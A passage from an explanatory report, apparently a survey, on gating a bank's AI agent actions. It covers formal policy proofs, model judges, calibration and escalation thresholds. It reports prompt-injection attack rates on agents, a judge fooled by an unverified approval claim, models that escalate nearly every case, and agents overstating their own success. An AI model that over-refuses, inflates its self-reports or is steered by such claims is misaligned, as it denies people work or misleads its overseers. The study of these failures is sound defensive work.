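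The generated rules also missed some unsafe runs. In one set of 300 ordinary runs, the hand-coded rules flagged 39.0% as unsafe, while the generated rules blocked only 30.3%. If both figures describe the same runs, the generated rules let at least 26 unsafe runs through.

### What a proof establishes

The hard critic looks for a fixed list of flaws. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, let the policy's authors state the properties they want and then prove them. ActGov also uses a model to draft rules, though it works from tool descriptions and recorded runs rather than from a legal text. It describes every proposed action with a fixed set of fields, each with a short list of possible values. A program called Z3, which searches for solutions to logical formulas, then looks for a counterexample:

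∃ r, v : Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v)

Here, r is one combination of field values and v is a verdict. The formula describes a case in which the policy returns a verdict that breaks the stated property. If Z3 finds such a case, the model revises the rules. If Z3 shows that there is none, the property holds for every combination of values. Administrators then review the rules before they go live.

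For the sanctions rule, the property might be "if payee_listed is true and authorised is false, the verdict is deny". A proof of this would cover every payment the bank could make, which testing cannot do. But it would show only that the code has the stated property, not that the code correctly expresses the law. The proof would remain valid if the screening software missed a misspelled name and set payee_listed to false. And if nobody remembered that control counts as well as ownership, no property would mention control and every proof would still succeed.

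It also doesn't show that the rules are usable. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks with planted instructions, ActGov's rules cut successful attacks on an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro from 8.6% to 0.7%, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. When Zhang and colleagues tried rules they had built for a different benchmark, AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks.

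Human review and a strong drafting model may both help. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds and people reviewed them. When other models drafted rules over five rounds, from less data and with no review, task completion on AgentDyn ranged from 28.3% to 53.3% depending on the model. Attack success never rose above 0.7%, so measuring it alone would have missed the difference in task completion.

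### Why "reasonable" resists a fixed rule

Better translation can't solve every problem, because the text sometimes has no exact meaning. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart used the term *open texture* to describe how general words have both plain and borderline cases, and no definition removes all of the borderline ones.

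His reasons were that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles was thinking of traffic and noise, and had probably never weighed a quiet park against a child's enjoyment of a toy car. Someone has to make that choice when the case arises. If a programmer makes it in advance by writing a list of vehicles, the code will return an answer for the toy car without anyone having considered whether that answer is good.

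Lawmakers deliberately leave room for judgment when they use words like "reasonable" and "suitable". Article 4 of the sanctions regulation, for example, refers to reasonable legal fees. The bank could encode this as a maximum of €300 an hour, but that would block a fair fee for a difficult case and allow an inflated one for a routine letter. Whether an investment is suitable for a client likewise depends on the client's aims, savings and ability to bear a loss, and on how these interact. A fixed limit can still be useful as a trigger for closer review, but it becomes a problem when the gate treats it as the definition of the word.

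Programmers met this difficulty decades before language models. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues encoded a large part of the 1981 Act as rules that a computer could run. The first provision translates well:

x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK after the Act took effect, and a parent of x was at that time a British citizen or settled in the UK

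The Act defines "settled" as being ordinarily resident with no time limit under immigration law. "Ordinarily resident" has no such precise definition, so courts have had to interpret it. The Act also requires an applicant for naturalisation to be "of good character". The program left these judgments to its user and worked out their legal consequences. This division of labour is still sensible, but an agent that handles thousands of payments a day can't ask a person about each one.

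### Model judges

A model judge reads the policy as written, so the policy needs no translation. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of errors by such judges, includes a typical prompt. The prompt describes the model's task as evaluating a customer-service agent and includes the full policy. It defines success as making every change that the user asked for and was entitled to, making no unauthorised changes, and following the policy. The judge reads the conversation, including the agent's tool calls and their results, and returns a probability between 0 and 1 that the agent succeeded. The prompt includes only the first 4,000 characters of each tool result, so the judge could miss a violation that appears only later in a long result.

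That judge scores finished conversations, but Google sells one that checks tool calls before they run. The feature, called "semantic governance policies", entered public preview on 29 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). An administrator writes a constraint in plain English, such as a ban on automated refunds above $75. When the agent proposes a tool call, a model uses the chat history and the list of tools to check whether the call fits the user's request and complies with the constraints. If an agent proposes refunding an $89 order, the system removes the call before it can run and returns a reason. Google Cloud presents the feature as a supplement to fixed access controls.

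The engine returns only "allow" or "deny", so a bank that wants a third option, such as sending a doubtful payment to a person, has to build that itself. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry-run mode that logs each verdict and its rationale without blocking anything. The bank could run the judge this way for a month and compare its verdicts with the compliance staff's.

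Google Cloud advises against vague terms in a judge's instructions, because the model performs better with a hard number such as a $50 limit than with "reasonable" or "expensive". But a rule gate can usually enforce a hard number exactly, and at much lower cost. The judge is still convenient because nobody has to write code, and it can use facts that appear only in the conversation.

Relying on the conversation is also risky. In an example from the same guidance, a constraint forbids launching a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user types that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the engine allows the launch without anyone checking with the vice president. A gate built like *NOMOS* would require that check. More generally, any text a judge reads can mislead it.

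### How often judges are wrong

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) recorded 2,160 episodes of agents working on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. When a judge reviewed the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. At that rate, about 180 of every 10,000 payments would get a different verdict on a second review. But the judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring of the final database on only 56.2% of episodes.

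Two people also labelled 120 of the episodes and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed a record against the policy. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the set-up, and giving it the policy document did not help. In one, the agent cancelled a flight reservation against the policy, and the judge missed the violation because the conversation ended smoothly. A stronger model passed six of the 11. Given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

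These judges seem to have done far worse than the judge in *Tether*'s tests, which caught about nine in ten attacks. A polite cancellation that breaks the rules looks like good service, so it is probably harder to spot than an attack on a computer, which looks suspicious. However, there were only eleven violations, and these judges reviewed whole conversations after the fact, which may be harder than checking one proposed call.

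Judges seem to do better with narrower questions. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, breaks each task into short true-or-false statements for the judge. The judge matched the consensus of human annotators on 250 of 278 statements, or 89.9%. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a manual check of 150 judge assessments of agents' errors found 89.3% correct. On *ShellBench*'s safety criteria, people confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. That judge made more false blocks than missed violations, while most of Im's judges missed violations far more often than they blocked wrongly, so one study's error rates don't reliably predict another judge's. The bank would have to measure both kinds of error on its own cases.

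### Using a model for one field

A mixed design uses a model to interpret ambiguous terms and leaves everything else to fixed rules. ActGov does this while the agent is running. Ordinary code fills in most of the fields that describe an action. For the few fields that require reading text, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, a model picks a value from a fixed list. The rules then determine the verdict from these fields.

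The bank could treat "control" the same way. A model would read the supplier's file and answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" to whether a listed person controls the company. The rule would block the payment on "yes" and send "unclear" cases to a human reviewer. The model would have the same role as the user of the 1986 nationality program. A wrong "no" would still let the payment through, even if someone had proved the rule correct. But the mistake would be in one named field, which is easier to find and measure than a mistake in a general verdict on the payment.

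A model judge's inputs need the same care. Im also tested gates that checked the evidence before a write, but they did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. In the episodes he traced, the gates rejected valid requests because the summary they received omitted facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had logged in.

### Rules and a model on the same 150 cases

*VeriWeave Govern* is one of the few studies to compare rule engines with a model on cases drawn from actual law. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian rules, with 50 each from public administration, company IT, and data and AI governance. Two annotators marked each scenario as allow, send to review or deny, without seeing each other's answers or any system's predictions. They agreed on all 150, with 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny.

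The rule engines were VeriWeave's own and two widely used ones, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. The model, Gemma 4 31B, received the facts of each case and summaries of the official sources.

| | Correct | Permitted cases sent to review | Forbidden cases sent to review | Cases wrongly allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each rule engine | 120 of 150 (80.0%) | 30 of 80 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 146 of 150 (97.3%) | 1 of 80 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 70 |

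The model was more accurate and no less safe on these cases. The rule engines would have unnecessarily sent more than a third of the permitted actions to a person. No system allowed anything it shouldn't have, but each had only 70 chances to do so, so the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 4%.

The three engines got the same score because they ran equivalent policies, and those policies caused the errors. The team had labelled the cases itself before the annotators began, and its labels differed from theirs on 30 cases. In all 30, the team chose "review" and both annotators chose "allow". The engines applied a stricter reading of the law than the annotators did. VeriWeave scored 98.9% on 60,000 synthetic cases, whose correct answers came from the same logic as the engine. A test of that kind can show that the code works as intended, but not whether its developers misread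 the law.

The comparison may overstate the model's ability. The two annotators agreed on all 150 legal questions, which is rare, and rated their confidence at 4.87 out of 5 on average, so the scenarios were probably clear, with few borderline terms. The annotators had to be familiar with a relevant field, such as data protection or IT risk, but did not have to be lawyers. Gemma also worked from much the same material as the people whose answers defined what was correct. The study covers one model in one run, so it doesn't show how often Gemma's answers would change if the test were repeated.

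The 30 errors are the more useful finding for the bank. They are all in the same direction, and each comes from a written rule that a lawyer can read and relax. The revised rules would then need to be tested on new cases, because these 150 would have been used to revise them.

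## Can an agent's uncertainty be measured?

An uncertainty gate can only be as reliable as the confidence score it uses. The bank's matching component gave the €8,400 invoice a score of 0.93. The score could have come from the model's token probabilities, from prompting the model to rate its confidence, from repeating the question and comparing the answers, or from a separate verifier. These methods often give different scores, and how well each one works depends on the model and the task.

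### Calibration and ranking

A score c is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

Pr(correct | c = p) = p

If confidence scores are calibrated, 93% of the invoices that score 0.93 should match their orders. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of zero.

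A gate also needs a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

A score can have one property without the other. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a score that never varies can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Suppose the bank's agent matches 1,000 invoices and gets 900 right (the figures are invented):

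| | On the 900 right matches | On the 100 wrong matches | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

With score A, any threshold leads to either paying every invoice or escalating every invoice. Score B is badly overconfident about the 100 wrong matches. A threshold of 0.95 would let them all through, but a threshold of 0.98 would stop exactly those 100. The bank could also recalibrate score B by replacing each score with the share of past matches with that score that were right. Recalibration can't repair score A, because it holds no information about which matches are wrong.

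### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.80, the product is 0.68. Long answers get low products even when they are right, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.91.

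Estimating uncertainty from a model's token probabilities takes almost no extra computation if the provider reveals them. But the estimate mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model may put all its probability on one order as the match for an invoice, but split that probability among a dozen ways of phrasing the answer.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Both methods require little computation, but they depend on the model's ability to detect its own mistakes.

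### Agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and check whether the answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) refines this method to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a different one, though only the random seed had changed.

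Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. If so, they go in the same group.
3. Add up the probability of the answers in each group and compute the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups:

SE(x) = − Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x)

Here x is the question, c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and P(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer falls in that group. If the token probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in group c can be used to estimate P(c | x), which worked about as well in their tests.

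Suppose the bank asks its agent five times which purchase order an invoice belongs to, and the answers are:

- "PO 1182"
- "Purchase order 1182."
- "It belongs to order 1182."
- "PO 1128"
- "The matching order is 1182."

Four answers mean the same thing and one differs, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2:

SE = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

The value would be 0 if all five answers agreed and ln 5 ≈ 1.61, the maximum, if all five differed. A program that compared exact wording would count five different answers here and return 1.61, even though the model nearly always named the same order.

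Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. The average was 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now far out of date, and the answers were single sentences. The grouping can also be wrong. When some samples gave the exact date a television service launched and others gave only the year, the method put them in separate groups and overestimated the uncertainty.

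### A separate verifier

A verifier is a second model that scores the first model's answer, or a whole run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built a very simple one. It computes 48 features from the token probabilities of a run, such as how confidence changes from one step to the next, and combines them in a logistic regression:

C = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of features, w and b are weights learned from runs with known outcomes, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1.

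On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.454 and an AUROC of 0.593. The verifier improved these to 0.102 and 0.706. On the much harder HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. The verifier's scores apparently reflected how often the agent fails on such questions, but did little to show which answers were wrong. A gate built on these scores would still sort cases poorly, despite the low ECE.

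### The signals on single answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four uncertainty signals on the same stored answers to science and mathematics questions. The full benchmark has 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. Only agreement among ten samples was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values whether or not the answer was right, though some reasoning models did slightly better. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, was close to 1 for many models regardless of the answer. Multiplying the confidence of each token gave scores near zero for every long answer.

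These were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger commercial models are better at stating their confidence, though this varies by model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Two models beat the human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.103, and was if anything underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367.

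A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27. Claude Opus 4.5 was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13, but its accuracy was only 41%.

A confidence threshold can miss most of a model's errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol on questions where the relevant evidence was buried. Of the 123 answers with a stated confidence, 118 were at 90% or higher. Those 118 had an average confidence of about 98%, but only 81% were right. Four of the other five were wrong. A gate with a threshold of 90% would therefore have caught four errors and missed 22. Claude Fable 5 was only mildly overconfident on the buried evidence and close to calibrated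 when the evidence was clean.

Models retain some ability to rank problems by how likely they are to solve them, even when the problems are at the limit of what they can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. On the 87 conjectures left after an audit, the stated probabilities predicted which ones the model would settle with an AUROC of 0.714.

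### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination partly to how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score. If developers tune models to score well on such benchmarks, they teach them to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

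They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a target of 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure expects to lose a full point by answering and should abstain.

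The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of today's overconfidence it explains, because an exam that ignores stated confidence rewards neither high numbers nor low ones. Training does seem to matter. A chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI shows that GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small search agents with a reward that penalised confidence in wrong answers. ECE fell by up to 68% while accuracy stayed competitive. AUROC also improved by up to 17%, so the agents had done more than lower all their confidence scores.

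The bank can apply the same idea without training anything. If it accepts "no matching order found" as an answer and sends those invoices to a person, the agent should be less likely to invent an order number.

### Errors over many steps

An agent's result depends on a chain of answers. If each step is right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the agent never repairs a mistake, then a run of t steps is right with probability pᵗ. At 1% error per step, 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so 20 steps go wrong about 18% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest run that succeeds with probability s:

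H = ln s / ln p

Small gains in per-step accuracy greatly increase the number of steps an agent is likely to complete without an error. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run drops to one half after about 69 steps. With 99.9%, this takes about 693 steps.

Real steps are not independent. If each of the same 20 steps fails 1% of the time, 1% of runs go wrong when the errors always occur together, and 20% go wrong when no two errors occur in the same run. Lin and colleagues use a coin to show how this affects confidence scores. Suppose an agent takes two steps, each succeeds half the time, and each gets a correct score of 0.5. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25 for the whole run. But if both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds. The product is wrong in both cases, even though the score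 for each step is calibrated. The bank therefore can't calculate its confidence in a payment by multiplying the confidences for reading the invoice, finding the order and looking up the supplier.

The error rate can also change during a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total, one word per turn. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free by turn 15. When the researchers planted errors in earlier turns, later accuracy fell further. Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reason before answering mostly did not. The formula also leaves out recovery, as when an agent retries a failed call or notices that a total looks odd.

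### False data and repeated mistakes

Some uncertainty lies outside the model. Nothing in its token probabilities or repeated answers reveals that an invoice is forged.

Tools can also make a model more confident than it should be. Xuan and colleagues measured a small model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in every set-up. On one set of general-knowledge questions, it rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 in an agent trained to search the web, although search nearly tripled overall accuracy. Running code had the opposite effect on competition mathematics, where confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.97 to 0.87, which is still far too high. A crash or an absurd number gives the model evidence of a mistake, but a plausible web page does not.

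Repeating a question doesn't help detect an error that a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 further answers to each question and separated errors that varied from errors that didn't. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones. This is almost true by definition, since answers that don't vary have zero entropy. The definition of P(True) doesn't force such a drop, but its AUROC also fell, from between 0.67 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.75. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones, so checking for agreement may catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

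A different model may catch errors that an agent's own model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Adding a verifier that read a second model's internal state improved detection of consistent errors for all four models tested.

### Scoring whole runs

Tests of coding agents show how far stated confidence can differ from results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 100 software tasks, then asked a reviewer built on the same model to inspect each finished change and estimate its chance of being correct.

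| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Newer models solve more of these tasks, which would narrow the gap between the first two columns even if they assessed themselves no better. The AUROC column is more worrying for a gate. Recalibration cut GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the ranking stayed near-random because recalibration doesn't reorder the scores. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs raised AUROC to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini but not for GPT, and with 100 tasks these differences could be chance.

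Tracking confidence during the run didn't help much either. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as far on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed. A gate that escalated whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted both successful and failing runs. Agreement between models wasn't a reliable signal either. Before any work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

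Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) give the broadest comparison of uncertainty signals for agents in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*. They tested how well each signal separated successful runs from failures, using five models, mostly small ones, on four sets of customer-service and other tool-use tasks. For the agreement signals, they ran each task three more times.

| Signal | Extra cost per task | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
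| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Model assesses its own run | One model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Runs use similar actions | Three runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Final messages agree | Three runs and a small model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Judge finds the same outcome | Three runs and three judge calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The means in the table overstate how well the first three signals work. Each signal has several variants, and its mean uses whichever variant did best for each model and set of tasks, which nobody knows in advance. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging a token-probability score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73. Using only the first turn gave 0.23, which means that failed runs usually scored higher than successful ones. Self-assessment with P(True) had an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark and 0.23 on airline tasks, though only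 ten of those airline runs had the rarer outcome. Agreement also failed when an agent was usually wrong, because most of the comparisons were then between two failures. Bouchard and Chauhan warn against using any of these scores as a safety gate without testing it on the model and tasks in question.

Lin and colleagues also found that, on runs of up to 50 steps, the agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of the current step. Pooling all the steps hid overconfidence late in the runs, so a bank that checks calibration should check early and late steps separately.

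Agreement is also harder to measure when an agent's actions have real effects. Bouchard and Chauhan scored runs that had already finished, but the bank can't pay an invoice four times to see whether the runs agree. It would have to repeat the runs in a simulated payment system, or have the agent choose only its next action several times before carrying any of them out. When Bouchard and Chauhan tried the second option with GPT-4o-mini on airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.588. The bank may do better to score one narrow question, such as which order an invoice belongs to. The agent can answer that question five times without moving any money, and it is close to the single-answer setting where agreement works best.

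## How is an uncertainty threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

The threshold determines whether the €8,400 payment goes out at a confidence of 0.93. The bank can choose the threshold by comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a review. Or it can set a limit on how often the agent may act wrongly and look for a threshold that would have kept the agent within that limit on past cases.

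### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's match is right, C the cost of a wrong payment and c the cost of a review. Assume for now that p is calibrated and that the reviewer catches every error. Paying then costs (1 − p)C on average and escalating costs c, so the agent should pay when

(1 − p)C ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c/C

Suppose a review costs €20 and paying an invoice has a 0.07 probability of being a mistake. If a wrong payment costs the bank €2,000 on average, after recovering what it can, the threshold is 1 − 20/2,000 = 0.99 and the invoice goes to a person. Paying it without review would cost 0.07 × €2,000 = €140 on average, seven times as much as the review. If the supplier is an old customer who returns money sent by mistake, a wrong payment might cost only €200. The threshold is then 0.90, the expected loss is €14, and the agent pays.

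The bank therefore needs different thresholds for different kinds of payment, and even for different answers to the same question. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether a river is too warm for salmon. They set a penalty of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With these penalties, the model may answer "safe" without review only if its chance of error is at most 1%, but it may answer "too warm" if that chance is at most 33%. Likewise, the bank's agent should need less confidence to hold an invoice than to pay it.

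The threshold depends on two costs that somebody has to estimate. In content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) defines c as review time multiplied by the reviewers' hourly pay, and C as the projected loss from customers who leave after an undetected error. The estimate of C is much less certain than the estimate of c.

The rule comes from C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. Chow assumed that the probabilities were fully known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in practice, and that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. But the estimates don't have to be exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether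 p is 0.88 or 0.96.

Confidence scores need to be accurate near the threshold. This is hard to check when the threshold is 0.99, because few past cases show whether a score of 0.99 really means one error in a hundred. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the risk of error from six kinds of signal. It ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But it led to higher costs, 0.567 a day against 0.416, because it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for plain confidence. The model had to estimate risks of around 1% from only 1,195 training cases.

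### Biased scores, and agents that choose for themselves

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that 1 − c/C is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when confidence is calibrated. They also prove that a constant bias in the score has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the bank's agent is overconfident by 0.05, a threshold of 0.90 lets through payments whose real chance of being right is 0.85. At €200 per error, each of these payments costs €30 on average, compared with €20 for a review.

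*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) concludes that if an agent's confidence score is miscalibrated, no threshold can make it escalate the mistakes it is confident about. This is true of mistakes that score as high as correct answers, but if every score is too high by the same amount, the bank could correct for that by raising its threshold to 0.95.

Alternatively, the agent can decide when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on tasks such as loan approval. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical prediction was for similar cases, let it make its own prediction, and asked whether to act on that prediction or escalate. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which are from the same family. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning they would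 escalate most cases even at perfect accuracy.

Telling the models the costs helped, mainly when they also reasoned before answering. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the right threshold is 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 64.7% of cases when the costs weren't mentioned, and in 87.1% when it was told the costs and reasoned more. The small Qwen3.5-9B rose from 62.0% to 78.8%. Training Qwen to write out the calculation raised its score to nearly 100%, as long as the prompt stated the accuracy. But the harness can do the calculation in a line of code, since it is only one division and one subtraction, so the bank should take the confidence score from the model and keep the threshold in the gate.

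### When reviewers miss errors

Real reviewers approve some wrong payments. If they miss a fraction m of errors, escalating costs c plus the expected cost of the errors they miss, m(1 − p)C. The agent should then act when

(1 − p)C ≤ c + m(1 − p)C, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c/((1 − m)C)

If reviewers miss half of all errors (m = 0.5), the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.98 for the €2,000 error and from 0.90 to 0.80 for the €200 error. The invoice at 0.93 still goes to a person if an error would cost €2,000, but the expected cost of escalating it rises from €20 to €90. Paying that invoice without review would be cheaper if reviewers missed more than about 86% of errors. Less accurate reviewers therefore justify paying more invoices without review, because each review catches fewer errors, even though the payments are no safer.

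This formula assumes that reviewers never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Yu and colleagues dropped that assumption too, using simulated reviewers. They show that escalation improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the escalated cases. Their model alone was right on 93% of those cases and 92.7% of all cases. Reviewers who were 95% accurate raised overall accuracy to 93.6%, and reviewers who were 90% accurate lowered it to 91.3%. With 70% accurate reviewers, a rule that took their accuracy into account escalated 36.8% of cases instead of 44.0% and cut the daily cost from 1.99 to 1.56.

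The review cost c isn't fixed either. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers' time as a shared resource, so a longer review of one case delays others. The bank's threshold and the length of the queue therefore affect each other. If delays raised the true cost of a review from €20 to €60, the threshold for the €2,000 error would fall from 0.99 to 0.97.

### Coverage against selective risk

Lowering the threshold lets the agent complete more cases, including more wrong ones. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff for agents that operate a phone. A trained model gives each proposed tap or swipe a risk score from 0 to 1, and the gate allows the action if the score is at or below a maximum. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for 1,075 held-out actions.

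| Highest risk score allowed | Actions executed | Coverage | Harmful actions executed | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 922 | 85.8% | 6 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 957 | 89.0% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 0.952 | 967 | 90.0% | 26 | 2.7% |

Researchers usually plot these figures as a curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical. At full coverage, the curve shows the agent's error rate with no gate. A useless score gives a flat line at that height, since escalating cases at random doesn't change the error rate of the rest. A good score keeps the curve near zero until coverage is high.

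When choosing a threshold, the share of harmful actions among those it newly allows matters more than the average risk across all allowed actions. Moving from the first row to the second adds 35 actions, of which 14 (40%) are harmful. By the cost rule, this step is worthwhile only if a harmful action costs less than 2.5 times as much as a review. The next step adds ten actions, six of them harmful. Selective risk is only 2.7% because it averages those ten actions with more than 900 safer ones.

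If an agent's error rate is above the target, it must escalate some minimum share of cases, however good its confidence score is. Suppose the agent is wrong on 24% of cases and the bank wants at most 10% errors among the cases it completes. Even a perfect score, which escalated only wrong cases, would have to escalate a fraction a that satisfies (0.24 − a)/(1 − a) ≤ 0.10, which means at least 15.6% of cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the general formula for this minimum. It is worth calculating before trying to improve the confidence score, because if the bank can't review 15.6% of cases, it needs a better agent.

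### Conformal risk control

A threshold that worked on past cases may have done so by chance. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that corrects for this and gives a guarantee about the next case. The uncertainty score doesn't have to be calibrated, but a score that ranks cases badly will cause many escalations.

The bank first collects a calibration set of n past invoices, each with the agent's confidence and the correct match. For any threshold t, let W(t) be the number of these invoices that the agent would have paid wrongly. If α is the limit on wrong actions, the bank chooses the lowest t for which

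(W(t) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

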